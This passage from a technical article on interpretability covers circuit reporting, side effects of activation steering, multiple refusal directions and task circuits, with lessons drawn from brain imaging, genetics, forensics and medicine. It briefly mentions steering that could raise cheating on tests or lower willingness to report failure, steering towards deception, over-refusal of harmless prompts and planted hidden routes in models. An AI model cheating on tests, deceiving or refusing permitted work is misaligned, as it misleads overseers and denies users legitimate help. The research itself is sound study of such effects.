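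| One circuit works on all prompts | One mechanism, or several that the search added together |

Interpreting the third row requires the repeated searches. If circuits from two searches on the same kind of prompt fail to transfer, the search is too noisy for us to learn anything from it about the difference between kinds of prompt.

### What to report

A published circuit is usually a diagram with a single faithfulness score. Someone who wants to use it needs more than that:

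- **How the score came about:** the measure, the replacement values and whether the evaluation was at edge or source level. A score under a second kind of ablation shows how much depends on the first.
- **The spread over repeated searches:** the range of faithfulness and the typical overlap between circuits, from resampled prompts and from at least a few reasonable changes of settings. This can be expensive. The extraction of the Pythia circuits took about 736 hours of GPU time with a search that tests edges one by one. The faster approximations make dozens of repeats affordable, at the price of more noise in each.
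- **The worst case:** a high percentile of the divergence from the full network, the number of independent prompts behind it and the ten or so worst prompts in full, since a pattern such as the romantic objects is visible only to someone who reads them.
- **Transfer in both directions:** the faithfulness of each circuit on each kind of prompt, with values above 1 left as they are.
- **The edges found in most searches:** the share of searches in which each edge appeared, and the performance of the circuit made up of those that appeared in more than half.

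A majority vote of this kind raised accuracy by about five percentage points in the Pythia models. The resulting circuit still needs its own test, because voting can discard essential parts. If a network has two equally good routes and each appears in half of the searches, neither gets a majority and the circuit contains neither. Stricter rules make such losses more likely. In Pythia-1.4b, the edges found in all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy, while those found in at least three recovered nearly all of it.

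## Measuring what else a direction or circuit affects

A developer who steers a model or edits a circuit usually wants to change one behaviour and leave the rest as they were. Testing only the target behaviour can't show that a change is specific in this sense. Other behaviours may also change because directions and circuits can be entangled. Directions for different concepts often overlap, so steering along one also changes the readings along others. Attention heads and MLPs often serve many tasks, so changing them for one task also affects the others.

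### Overlapping directions

Take two directions u and v, each of length 1, with an angle θ between them. Steering by s along u changes the reading on v by

(h + s·u)·v − h·v = s·(u·v) = s·cos θ

Suppose u = (1, 0) stands for "concise" and v = (0.6, 0.8) for "expert". Their cosine is 0.6, so steering by 5 along u raises the "concise" reading by 5 and the "expert" reading by 3, whatever the activation was before. Steering along one direction leaves the reading along another unchanged only if the two are at right angles.

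One remedy is to subtract the overlap. The direction u − 0.6·v is (0.64, −0.48), and moving along it leaves the "expert" reading unchanged. However, raising the "concise" reading by 5 now takes a push of length 6.25 instead of 5, and a longer push is more likely to move activations outside their normal range.

These figures describe readings at one layer, and the behaviour need not follow them. Later layers may not use the part of the activation that moved, so the reading can rise by 3 without changing the behaviour. They may also respond only above a threshold, so that a rise from 3 to 6 has an effect but a rise from 1 to 4 does not. The direction that best reads a concept may differ from the one that triggers the behaviour. Finally, a model's output becomes part of its input as it writes. A push towards longer answers leaves more room for caveats and examples, which affect the text that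 follows, even if the directions for length and for caveats are at right angles.

### Building a cross-effect matrix

The alternative to calculating side effects is to measure them. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, did this for 67 behaviours in three models: Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. The behaviours range from giving examples to detecting harmful intent. The result is a cross-effect matrix, with a row for each behaviour the team steered and a column for each behaviour it scored. The procedure has six steps:

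1. Compute a difference-of-means direction for each behaviour, and keep those that reliably change their own behaviour in the intended direction. Between 47 and 52 of the 67 passed in each model.
2. For each direction, find the widest range of strengths at which the text stays normal. The team set limits on repetition and on how improbable the unsteered model finds the text.
3. Steer at five evenly spaced strengths within that range and collect four answers per strength on each of 96 prompts. The prompts come from six settings, including coding, emotional support and borderline-harmful requests, because a behaviour can only change where it has a chance to occur.
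4. Have a separate language model score every answer on all 67 behaviours. Most of the scales run from 1 to 4.
5. For each prompt, fit a straight line to the scores against the steering strength. Average the slopes over the prompts and multiply by the width of the range.
6. Test whether each average differs from zero, given how much the slopes vary between prompts, and treat the rest as zero.

To illustrate step 5, suppose the strengths are −0.06, −0.03, 0, 0.03 and 0.06, and the average scores for "gives examples" are 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.2 and 2.3. The slope is 0.039/0.009, or about 4.3, and the strengths span 0.12, so steering from one end to the other changes the score by about 0.52.

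For step 6, the test statistic is

t = average slope / (standard deviation of the slopes / √96)

If the slopes have a standard deviation of 15, t is 4.3/1.53, or about 2.8, which gives a p-value of about 0.006. Each Gemma matrix involves 3,432 such tests, so the team applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. In Gemma-3-4B, where 1,124 effects passed, the correction gives a p-value threshold of about 0.016.

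The full matrix takes about 128,000 answers per model. A developer testing a single direction needs only that direction's row, which takes 1,920 answers (96 × 20). For the "desperate" direction in Claude, the columns could include cheating on tests, code quality, willingness to report failure and sympathy towards distressed customers.

### Side effects in three models

| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
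|---|---|---|---|
| Tested effects that were significant | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Median size of a significant effect | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Pairs of behaviours with opposite effects on each other | 39 | 95 | 53 |
| Variation explained by the cosine | 6% | 1% | 19% |
| Variation explained by the best version of the cosine | 22% | 23% | 19% |

On average, each direction significantly changed between 22 and 33 other behaviours. Most of these changes were small, but some were as large as an intended effect. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards clear explanations of policy raised the score for initiative by 1.09 points. In a small control, random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007, even at 7.5 times the usual strength, so the changes are unlikely to come from simply disturbing the model.

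A single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variation in each matrix. It ranges from short, minimal answers to answers with initiative, examples and step-by-step help. Many side effects are therefore changes in how much the model elaborates. The pattern involves more than length, which explains at most 19% of the variation. About half of the significant effects consist mostly of something other than this pattern, including most of the effects on safety behaviours in the Gemma models. A developer who checks only whether answers got longer would miss those safety effects.

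The effects are often asymmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs in which both effects were significant, 18–26% had opposite signs. At least 95% of these pairs kept both signs in separate analyses of each half of the prompts.

The cosine between u and v is the same in both directions, so when their effects on each other have opposite signs, it gives the wrong sign for one of them. This limits its accuracy on mutual effects to between 87% and 91%. Ong and colleagues also tried five variants of the cosine, but the best one differed between models, and finding it required measuring the matrix first.

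They then built a forecaster that predicts steering effects without any steering runs. It uses a linear map W, trained on ordinary text, to predict activations four or five layers after the steering layer. Each behaviour has a probe r at that later layer, and the forecast for steering along v is (W·v)·r. Among the tenth of effects with the largest forecasts, the forecast had the right sign in 68–78% of cases, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign.

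The forecaster ranks side effects better than the plain cosine does, but it isn't clearly better at predicting signs. The cosine got 66–75% of signs right in the same test, and the differences of one to four points are within the margin of error. The forecaster's main advantage is that it also covers behaviours for which no working direction exists.

The forecaster is also poor at finding the largest effects, because their size depends mostly on the behaviour affected. Some behaviours change whichever direction the researcher steers. When the team flagged the five behaviours with the largest average response to other directions, 42–54% of those were among the largest effects, compared with 25–34% for the forecaster. Calculating those averages requires a matrix of measured effects, but a developer who has one for a model can reuse it to decide which behaviours to check for each new direction.

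All these results have two limits. The matrix averages over settings, and the data were too noisy to show how an effect in coding differs from the same effect in emotional support. In Gemma-3-4B, these differences correlated at only 0.28 between two halves of the data. The scores also depend on the language model that assigned them. A second model largely agreed (0.93), but a human rater's scores met the team's preset standard on only 4 of 15 behaviours. The rater was one of the researchers, who corrected ratings drafted by a language model. The evidence that side effects are common is therefore stronger than the evidence about any one labelled pair.

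### Variation between prompts and behaviours

The intended effect can vary between prompts too. If steering raises a score by 1 on 70 prompts and lowers it by 1 on 30, the average is +0.4, and the direction looks weak but harmless. Anyone who reports a steering effect should therefore also report the share of prompts on which it went the wrong way. (The effect can also change during a conversation, as it did for the factuality direction in Gemma.)

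Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours to find a way to predict which ones would respond. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100. As they increased the steering strength, expression of the behaviour typically rose to a peak and then fell, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. A test at one strength could therefore miss an effect or exaggerate the loss of coherence and relevance.

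Steering worked much better for some types of behaviour than for others:

| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Personas, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

They suggest that steering can strengthen a disposition the model already has but cannot supply knowledge about a person. However, the ranking of personality traits above personas is uncertain, because personas reached higher peaks than traits in their experiment on steering strength.

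Steering had severe side effects. Relevance averaged 44.0, compared with about 80 with prompting, and coherence averaged 49.3, compared with about 88. These averages cover all trials, which probably include strengths well past the best one, so a carefully chosen strength should reduce relevance and coherence less.

How widely a direction separated the positive and negative training examples explained almost none of the variation in steering success across the 50 behaviours (R² = 0.002). With 50 data points, the 95% margin of error still allows a weak relationship, with an R² of up to about 0.10. It is also unclear what was measured, since Bas and Novak describe separation once as a distance between activations and once as a difference between the examples' behaviour scores.

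Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis, reports that two geometric measures do predict reliability. The thesis covers 36 sets of two-choice questions about behaviour and personality, with Llama 2-7B-Chat. The first measure is the agreement between training pairs:

agreement = average of cos(d_i, v)

Here d_i is the difference between the positive and negative activation in pair i, and v is the average of these differences. If two pairs have the differences (1, 0) and (0, 1), v is (0.5, 0.5) and the agreement is 0.71. If both differences are (1, 1), the agreement is 1. Low agreement means that the differences point in different directions, so v may not be close to any of them.

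The second measure is how well the positive and negative activations separate along v. This may not contradict the result for the 50 behaviours, because "separation" can refer to different quantities. A discriminability index, one of the measures in the thesis, divides the distance between the two averages by the spread within each group. Suppose two behaviours both have averages 4 units apart. If the first has a spread of 1, its index is 4 and its groups hardly overlap, while if the second has a spread of 8, its index is 0.5 and its groups overlap heavily.

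The studies also differ in their models, in the type of answer and in what they count as success, so neither refutes the other. For a developer, the agreement between pairs is worth measuring because it takes almost no extra computation once the activations exist. Low agreement is a reason to expect trouble, but high agreement doesn't replace a test on new prompts.

Braun also compared seven ways of wording the training prompts. The wordings produced clearly different directions for the same behaviour, but the directions worked about equally well. This is direct evidence against the claim that a behaviour has a unique direction, and it means the cross-effects measured for one direction may not apply to another with the same name.

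### Variation between models

Most steering methods come from papers that tried only a few models. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested three published methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Two of the methods try to replace worked examples in a prompt. A function vector adds up the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts that contain examples, and the researcher adds the sum to a run without examples. A task vector instead copies one layer's activation from a prompt with examples. Across 11 word tasks, such as naming antonyms or capitals, the results were:

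| Method | Recovered over half of the accuracy with five examples | Recovered over 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector, standard settings | 47% of model-task pairs | 20% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 52% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 35% |

Even these figures are optimistic, because the team took the best result over all layers and settings for each pair. The third method, DoLa, compares a model's predictions at different layers to favour factual answers. It clearly improved truthfulness scores for the original Llama and for Pythia, but helped the other eight models little or not at all and sometimes made them worse.

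None of the three methods uses a difference of means, so the percentages don't apply to directions like "desperate". The comparison still shows that a method's success on one model is weak evidence that it will work on another. Da Silva and colleagues found no consistent pattern in the models' architecture or training that explained the differences, so for now each model needs its own test.

### Refusal as several directions

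A model can have more than one refusal direction, although researchers often speak of "the refusal direction". In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of request. Some concern safety, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Others cover requests that are incomplete, exceed the model's abilities or treat it as a person, and one covers harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses. In Gemma-2-9B, cosine similarities between the directions were typically 0.4–0.6, and several pairs were nearly perpendicular. Directions for the safety categories were more similar to one another than to the rest.

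A typical cosine of 0.5 between these directions is not evidence of a shared refusal component, because the method itself can produce it. Ten of the 11 directions run from the same average over benign prompts to the average for their own category. If two of these ten are equally long and have a cosine of 0.5, the three averages form an equilateral triangle, so the two kinds of refusal are as far from each other as each is from the benign prompts.

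When Joad and colleagues steered towards refusal, however, the directions had similar effects. Their test set had 100 prompts that a model should refuse and 100 that it should answer, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each. In Gemma, every direction raised the refusal rate to 92–100% on the prompts it should refuse and 93–100% on those it should answer. They conclude that the directions share one trade-off, in which a given gain in correct refusals comes with about the same increase in wrong ones, whichever direction is used.

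The evidence for that conclusion is weak at these strengths, because a model that refuses nearly everything has refusal rates close to 100% for both harmful and harmless prompts, whichever direction caused the refusals. A fairer comparison would adjust the strength of each direction until the model refused, say, 75% of the harmful prompts, and then compare how often it refused harmless ones. The team also steered at lower strengths and reports the same overall trade-off, though refusals rose more gradually for the categories unrelated to safety. One exception was the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen-7B, which left both rates near their starting point of 50%.

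The directions did differ in how the model refused. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person made it stress that it isn't human, and the one for incomplete requests made it say briefly that it was confused. A score that records only whether the model refused doesn't capture this difference. A cross-effect matrix would need separate columns for the tone of a refusal and the reason given for it.

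A common safety check is also less reliable if a model has several refusal directions. Developers compare a new steering direction with a single refusal direction and take a low cosine to mean that refusals won't change. Ong and colleagues tested this on 26 directions in Gemma-3-4B. In three versions of the test, the correlation between the cosine and the measured effect on refusal was between 0.01 and 0.24, below the roughly 0.39 needed for significance with 26 directions. A steering direction that has a low cosine with one refusal direction may have a higher one with another, and even if it has a low cosine with all of them, it could still affect refusals through later layers.

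### Circuits that serve every task

Removing each task's circuit in turn and measuring accuracy on every task gives the equivalent of a cross-effect matrix for circuits. Li and Subramani did this for six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification (IOI), multiple-choice questions about object colours, and the easy and hard halves of a science exam. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families.

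Each task's circuit contained every unit that scored in the top 10% on at least half of the task's 1,000 examples. The units were either whole components (attention heads and MLPs) or single MLP neurons. The scores came from two methods. EAP-IG uses gradients to estimate how much patching each unit would change the answer, and RelP does the same with modified gradients.

Two measures summarise the results. Reuse is the average share of an example's own circuit that belongs to the task's circuit, so a high value means that the circuit is consistent across examples. The specificity gap for task A is

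gap(A) = drop on A without A's circuit − average drop on A without another task's circuit

If removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 percentage points, and removing other circuits lowers it by 58 on average, the gap is 2 points, and the addition circuit has little to do with addition in particular.

| Units | Method | Median reuse | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
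| Components | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Components | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Component circuits are consistent across examples but not specific, while neuron circuits are specific but barely recur. This contrast also holds with mean ablation, where the gaps were 1.6 and 6.9 points for components and 36.1 and 30.7 points for neurons. The 5.4-point gap for RelP comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, which had gaps of about 13 points each. The gaps for the other three models were within about a point of zero.

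Specificity was probably low because the component circuits consisted largely of the same MLPs. Gemma-2-2B has 26 MLPs and 208 attention heads, so a circuit with 10% of its components has about 23. More than 90% of the components EAP-IG selected were MLPs, so every task's circuit contained most of the MLPs in the model. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLPs. The other three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, which is unrelated to any particular task.

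A gap can also be near zero because both removals do so much damage that no difference remains. Li and Subramani therefore also removed only the components that were in one task's circuit but not in another's. For addition, this eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks. For each of the other five tasks, it did about as much damage to other tasks as to the task itself, or more.

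Neurons that recur across examples can be important even when overall reuse is low. If each example's circuit were a random tenth of the neurons, almost none would appear in half of the examples. Removing the neurons that did recur severely damaged performance on most tasks. The exception was IOI, where accuracy did not change. A possible explanation comes from a follow-up with SAE features in Gemma-2-2B. Removing the 256 features that recurred across IOI prompts left accuracy at 100%, while removing each prompt's own top features made the correct name far less likely. The recurring features probably represent the sentence template, and the features that select the name change from prompt to prompt.

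SAE features did not resolve the conflict between consistency and specificity either. Their circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits. Reuse was 17.3% for SAE features and 9.4% for neurons in the same model, both far below the 91–100% for components.

Component circuits depended more on the method used to find them than on the task. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.23, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56. Neuron circuits were more specific to their tasks. The two methods agreed only slightly (0.16), but circuits for different tasks had almost nothing in common, except those for the two halves of the science exam.

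### Choosing where to edit

These results suggest that a component circuit is a poor guide to where to edit a model. If a developer wants to remove one ability and its circuit contains 20 MLPs, removing or retraining them will damage other abilities about as much as the target ability. The results apply less directly to small edits such as ROME's, and Li and Subramani make a similar reservation about steering, which changes a direction rather than a whole component. The side effects of such edits need to be measured separately.

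A neuron circuit is a better starting point, but even with a large specificity gap, editing one can harm other tasks. In Gemma-2-2B, removing a task's own neuron circuit eliminated all of the model's accuracy on addition and 55–72% of its accuracy on the colour and science tasks. Removing another task's circuit still eliminated 26–31% of its accuracy on these tasks. Because so few neurons recur, editing only the recurring ones may also miss inputs for which the model relies on other neurons.

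The gap also compares the wrong two numbers for this purpose. It keeps the task fixed and changes the circuit, whereas an editor keeps the circuit fixed and needs to know what happens to each task. Here is an invented example with two tasks:

| Circuit removed | Drop on addition | Drop on IOI |
|---|---|---|
| Addition circuit | 60 | 50 |
| IOI circuit | 10 | 20 |

The specificity gap for addition is large, at 60 − 10 = 50 points. But removing the addition circuit lowers performance by 60 points on addition and 50 on IOI, a difference of only 10. This second comparison, along the row, is the one that matters to a developer who removes the circuit. The two comparisons always give the same result when averaged over all tasks, so the published averages are still valid, but the gap for a single task can be misleading.

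Anyone who edits a model should report the effect on the target task and the damage to every other task tested, next to the damage from an edit of the same size to randomly chosen units. The other tasks should include close relatives of the target, such as subtraction for an edit to addition, as well as unrelated tasks. Whether the damage is acceptable depends on the intended use. For a coding assistant, losing 5 points on poetry may not matter, but a small change in how often it reports its own errors might.

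## What other fields learned from reading patterns as facts

People in brain imaging, population genetics, medicine, forensic science and intelligence analysis have all at some point relied on patterns and inferred more from them than they supported. In each field, someone found a test that exposed the mistake, and a working rule followed. Most of these rules apply to feature directions and circuits with little change.

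### Searching thousands of places at once

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) estimates brain activity from blood oxygen in tens of thousands of small blocks of tissue, called voxels. Researchers compare each voxel's signal during a task with its signal at rest and mark the voxels where the difference is statistically significant. Readers tend to assume a marked cluster is where the brain does the task.

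Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations, and asked it which emotion each person was feeling. They first presented the study, *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, as a poster in 2009. With a threshold of p < 0.001 and a minimum cluster size of three voxels, their analysis found an active cluster of 81 cubic millimetres in the brain cavity and a smaller one in the spinal column.

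A scan has about 130,000 voxels, so about 130 will pass p < 0.001 by chance. Simulations had shown that a threshold of p < 0.005 with a minimum cluster size of ten voxels finds clusters in pure noise almost every time, though many researchers thought a strict threshold and a minimum cluster size were protection enough. When the team corrected for the number of tests, no voxel in the salmon remained significant, even after they raised the permitted error rate from 5% to 25%. Every major software package offered such corrections, yet 26% of the fMRI studies they checked in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008 had not used one.

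The resulting rule is to correct for the size of the search. Bennett and colleagues add that the Bonferroni correction is too strict for brain scans, because activity in neighbouring voxels rises and falls together, so tests on them are not independent. The same is probably true of neighbouring layers in a transformer, since they share most of the residual stream. Repeating the whole search on random networks accounts for this overlap.

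Even after correcting for multiple comparisons, researchers can make the mistake of choosing voxels because they correlate strongly with something and then reporting that correlation as the finding. Suppose a researcher checks 1,000 meaningless features against a behaviour score on 50 examples. The best feature will correlate with the score at about 0.45 by chance, but its correlation on 50 new examples will be near zero. Researchers can avoid this mistake by choosing features on one half of the data and measuring the correlation on the other. Bennett and colleagues accept a looser threshold for selection in that case, because the second half will expose the false positives.

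### Choices in the analysis

Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, gave 70 teams the same fMRI data from 108 people making risky decisions. The teams used their usual methods to test nine hypotheses, each predicting activity in a particular brain region, and no two teams chose the same analysis steps.

For one hypothesis, 84% of teams reported a significant result. For each of three others, only 6% did, and for the remaining five, between 21% and 37% did. On average, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority, and the maximum possible is 50%. Even the three least supported hypotheses each had four teams that reported a significant result, so a researcher who wanted a positive finding for any of the nine could have reached one with an analysis that a working laboratory had used.

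Before the teams applied their thresholds, most of their brain maps were fairly similar, yet some teams with closely matching maps gave opposite answers. Applying one threshold and one set of region boundaries to every team's maps left about as much variation as before, so differences in those choices do not seem to explain the disagreement. Some of it came from errors. For two hypotheses, seven teams had maps that showed the opposite pattern to the main group's, and four of the seven had failed to separate the brain's response to possible gains from its general response to the task.

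Researchers also expected far more positive results than the teams reported. In betting markets, people from the 70 teams predicted that an average of 60% of teams would report a significant effect, and outsiders predicted 69%, but the true average was under a third.

Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues recommend running several reasonable analyses and sharing the unthresholded maps. When they combined those maps across teams, they found support for four hypotheses, three of which most teams had rejected. A majority vote on the yes/no answers would have discarded weak evidence that was consistent across many analyses. For circuits, the equivalent is averaging the edge scores from several searches before applying a threshold, instead of counting how often each edge passed the threshold.

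*Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* points out that combining analyses assumes every one is correct, but at least four of these were not. Seventy analyses of one dataset also can't replace a second dataset. To help find out which analysis choices affect the results, Germani, Fromont and colleagues (2025) published the results of 24 typical analyses on 1,080 people in *HCP Multi-Pipeline*. The closest equivalent in interpretability is Mahale's comparison of thousands of search settings, which covers only GPT-2 Small on one task.

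### Patterns that the method itself produces

In the late 1970s, the geneticist Luca Cavalli-Sforza and his colleagues applied principal component analysis to gene frequencies across continents. They mapped each component and found smooth gradients and waves, which they read as traces of ancient expansions, such as the spread of early farmers across Europe.

*Interpreting principal component analyses of spatial population genetic variation* (Novembre and Stephens, 2008) showed that the same shapes can appear without any expansion. If people mostly have children with others who live nearby, genetic similarity falls with distance, which is enough to produce wave patterns in the components.

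A small example shows how. Suppose four towns lie in a row. The covariance of their gene frequencies is 1 for a town with itself, 0.75 for neighbours, 0.5 for towns two steps apart and 0.25 for the two ends. After subtracting the average over the towns, the principal components (scaled so that the largest entry is 1) are:

| Component | Town A | Town B | Town C | Town D | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
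| First | 1 | 0.41 | −0.41 | −1 | 68% |
| Second | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 20% |
| Third | 0.41 | −1 | 1 | −0.41 | 12% |

The three components are a half, one and one and a half cosine waves, calculated from distance alone. On a map, however, the first looks like a population spreading from one end of the row to the other, and the second seems to set the centre apart from both ends.

*Sines of expansion* (2008), a post on the genetics blog Popgen Ramblings, notes that the same patterns occur in greenish warblers, which makes these maps a poor way to detect the human expansions but does not disprove them. According to *Simulation of Molecular Data under Diverse Evolutionary Scenarios*, Olivier François and colleagues simulated the spread of farmers across Europe and found that a real expansion often produces a gradient at right angles to its direction of travel, because gene variants at the moving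 front can become common by chance. A gradient can therefore appear without an expansion, and when there was one, the gradient may point the wrong way. *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation* (Frichot, Schoville and colleagues, 2012) offers a method that corrects for the effect of distance.

The lesson is to generate data with the same basic structure but without the supposed cause, then see whether the pattern still appears. The same mistake is easy to make with neural networks when inputs have a natural order, such as years, temperatures or positions in a text. If a model gives similar activations to neighbouring years, the main axes of variation will tend to form gradients and arcs, however the model uses dates. A random network may not show this effect, because it hasn't been trained to give 1990 and 1991 similar activations. A better baseline is a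 set of artificial activations with the same similarities as the real ones. If they produce the same arc, its shape is not evidence of a special mechanism for dates, and only an intervention can show whether later layers use the arc.

### Evidence that fits several explanations

Brain imaging studies normally establish that a mental process activates a region. In many of them, researchers then reason backwards from an active region to the process. *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (Poldrack, 2006) calls this reverse inference. One study compared the brains of mother rats while they suckled their pups and while they received cocaine. Suckling produced more activity in the striatum, a region associated with reward. The researchers concluded that rats find suckling more rewarding than the drug, which follows only if nothing but reward activates the striatum.

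Bayes' theorem shows how much such an inference is worth:

P(process | active) = P(active | process) · P(process) / P(active)

Poldrack applied this to the common inference that activity in Broca's area, on the left side of the brain, means a person is using language. In a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons, the region was active in 166 of the 869 that involved language (19.1%) and in 199 of the other 2,353 (8.5%), so activity is about 2.3 times as likely with language as without it. Seeing that activity should raise a researcher's confidence that language is involved from 50% to 69%, or from 20% to 36%. By a common convention, a ratio below 3 is weak evidence.

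These figures are for a cube 20 millimetres wide. The ratio rose to 4.5 with a 4-millimetre cube and fell to 1.7 with a 40-millimetre cube. The region researchers usually call Broca's area has the volume of a 28-millimetre cube, so the typical inference was probably weaker than the calculation suggests. The estimates also depend on the database's coarse categories, which group many different processes under "language".

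Before inferring a mental process from activity in a brain region, researchers should check how often the region is active when the process is absent. In a later article, Poldrack explains that activity in a region is weak evidence for any one kind of task if many kinds activate it. Poldrack (2008) concludes that this kind of inference, called reverse inference, is most useful for suggesting the next experiment. "The feature fired, so the model is desperate" is also a reverse inference, so researchers should check how often the feature fires when the model is not desperate.

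Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, argued similarly in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) that evidence which fits every hypothesis has no diagnostic value, however much of it there is. A high temperature shows that a patient is ill but hardly helps a doctor decide between illnesses. Heuer wanted to stop analysts from collecting evidence for a favourite explanation without checking whether it also fits the others. In his method, the analysis of competing hypotheses, the analyst lists all plausible explanations, marks each item of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each one, and prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it.

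For the "desperate" direction in Claude, the competing labels might be "desperation", "money trouble" and "bad news". A high reading on the message about eviction and lost savings fits all three, and more messages about debt would not help to choose between them. A passage about a hiker lost in a blizzard would separate "desperation" from "money trouble". A calm report of a distant relative's death would help to separate "desperation" from "bad news".

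Heuer's principle about evidence is sound logic, but experiments on the full method have had mixed results. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2008), Lehner, Adelman and colleagues found that the method reduced the tendency to favour an initial belief only among people with no professional experience of analysis. In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018), Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami compared analysts trained in the method with untrained colleagues. The trained group judged the usefulness of information better, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up correctly, then averaging them across analysts, worked much better and cut the average error by 61%. A table of rival labels is therefore a good way to choose the next test, but filling one in gives little reason to trust the verdict.

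### Methods and experts tested on known answers

Neuroscientists rarely know how the brain performs a task, so they can't easily tell whether a method has given the right answer. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard methods to a system that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 chip from the Apple I and other early computers. They simulated its 3,510 transistors while it started up three video games, then disabled the transistors one at a time:

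| Effect of disabling a transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| Every game still starts | 1,565 |
| No game starts | 1,560 |
| Two of the three games fail | 200 |
| One game fails | 186 |

The chip has no parts for particular games, although the usual reasoning would label some of the 186 transistors "Donkey Kong transistors". Its transistors form adders, registers and other general circuits, and a transistor can matter to just one game because that game happens to need a certain operation while starting. The choice of intervention probably also mattered. Jonas and Kording disabled a transistor by forcing it permanently on. Forcing it off might have produced a different list, just as the replacement value changes the result of an ablation.

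Other methods also found real patterns that explained little. The activity of some transistors followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although none of those examined had a direct role in setting it. A method that reduced all the activity to six patterns over time recovered the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory, but knowing about these signals does not explain how the chip adds two numbers. A test for which areas influence which others correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator (where the chip holds its working result), but for one game it missed the influence in the other direction.

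Jonas and Kording accept that the comparison is limited because brains differ from chips in many ways, and they describe their use of the methods as naive. Disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been running code that isolated one operation, and people who knew to look for an adder might have found one. They reply that nobody has reason to trust a method on a brain if it can't explain a simple chip.

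Interpretability researchers have begun to follow the resulting rule of trying a method first on a system whose workings they know. Shi and colleagues used compiled networks, Korznikov and colleagues used artificial features, and Liu and Chen planted hidden routes in language models. In the last two studies, methods that look convincing on ordinary models often gave wrong answers.

Forensic science applied the same idea to experts. Examiners who compare fingerprints, bullets or hairs used to cite their training and experience to support their conclusions, and sometimes claimed to be practically certain. In 2002, the FBI used DNA to recheck 80 apparent matches from microscopic hair comparisons and found that 9 were between hairs from different people. In *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel that advises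 the US president, insisted on measured error rates instead of training and experience. Error rates can be measured by giving examiners many pairs of samples whose true source the organisers know.

Fingerprint examiners in one such study declared 6 false matches in 3,628 comparisons of prints from different people, or about 1 in 600. PCAST wanted courts to hear the upper end of the margin of error, which was 1 in 306. In a study from another laboratory, the upper end was 1 in 18. For bullets and cartridge cases, PCAST found only one well-designed study. Its examiners made 22 false matches and gave 735 inconclusive answers in 2,178 comparisons. The error rate is 1.0% if the total includes inconclusive answers and 1.5% if it leaves them out, as PCAST did. Anyone who lets a language model answer "unclear" when testing feature labels has to choose whether to include those answers in the total,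 and should report both figures.

A researcher who feels sure of a feature's label after reading its top examples is in the position examiners were in before anyone measured their accuracy. A team could measure how often such judgments are right by mixing directions of known meaning, such as probes for a word's first letter, with the unlabelled features and counting how often the labeller names the known ones correctly.

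### A predictor that is not a cause

People who have frequent premature heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die than those who don't. Doctors prescribed drugs that could suppress these beats, believing this would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that belief by randomly assigning patients to the drugs or a placebo.

Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) reported the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on a drug had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is about 37 more deaths than the placebo rate would have produced. The drugs did suppress the extra beats in these patients. Every patient had gone through a trial period before random assignment, and only those whose extra beats the drugs suppressed could continue. The drugs changed the predictor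 as intended but increased deaths, probably because they could trigger fatal heart rhythms.

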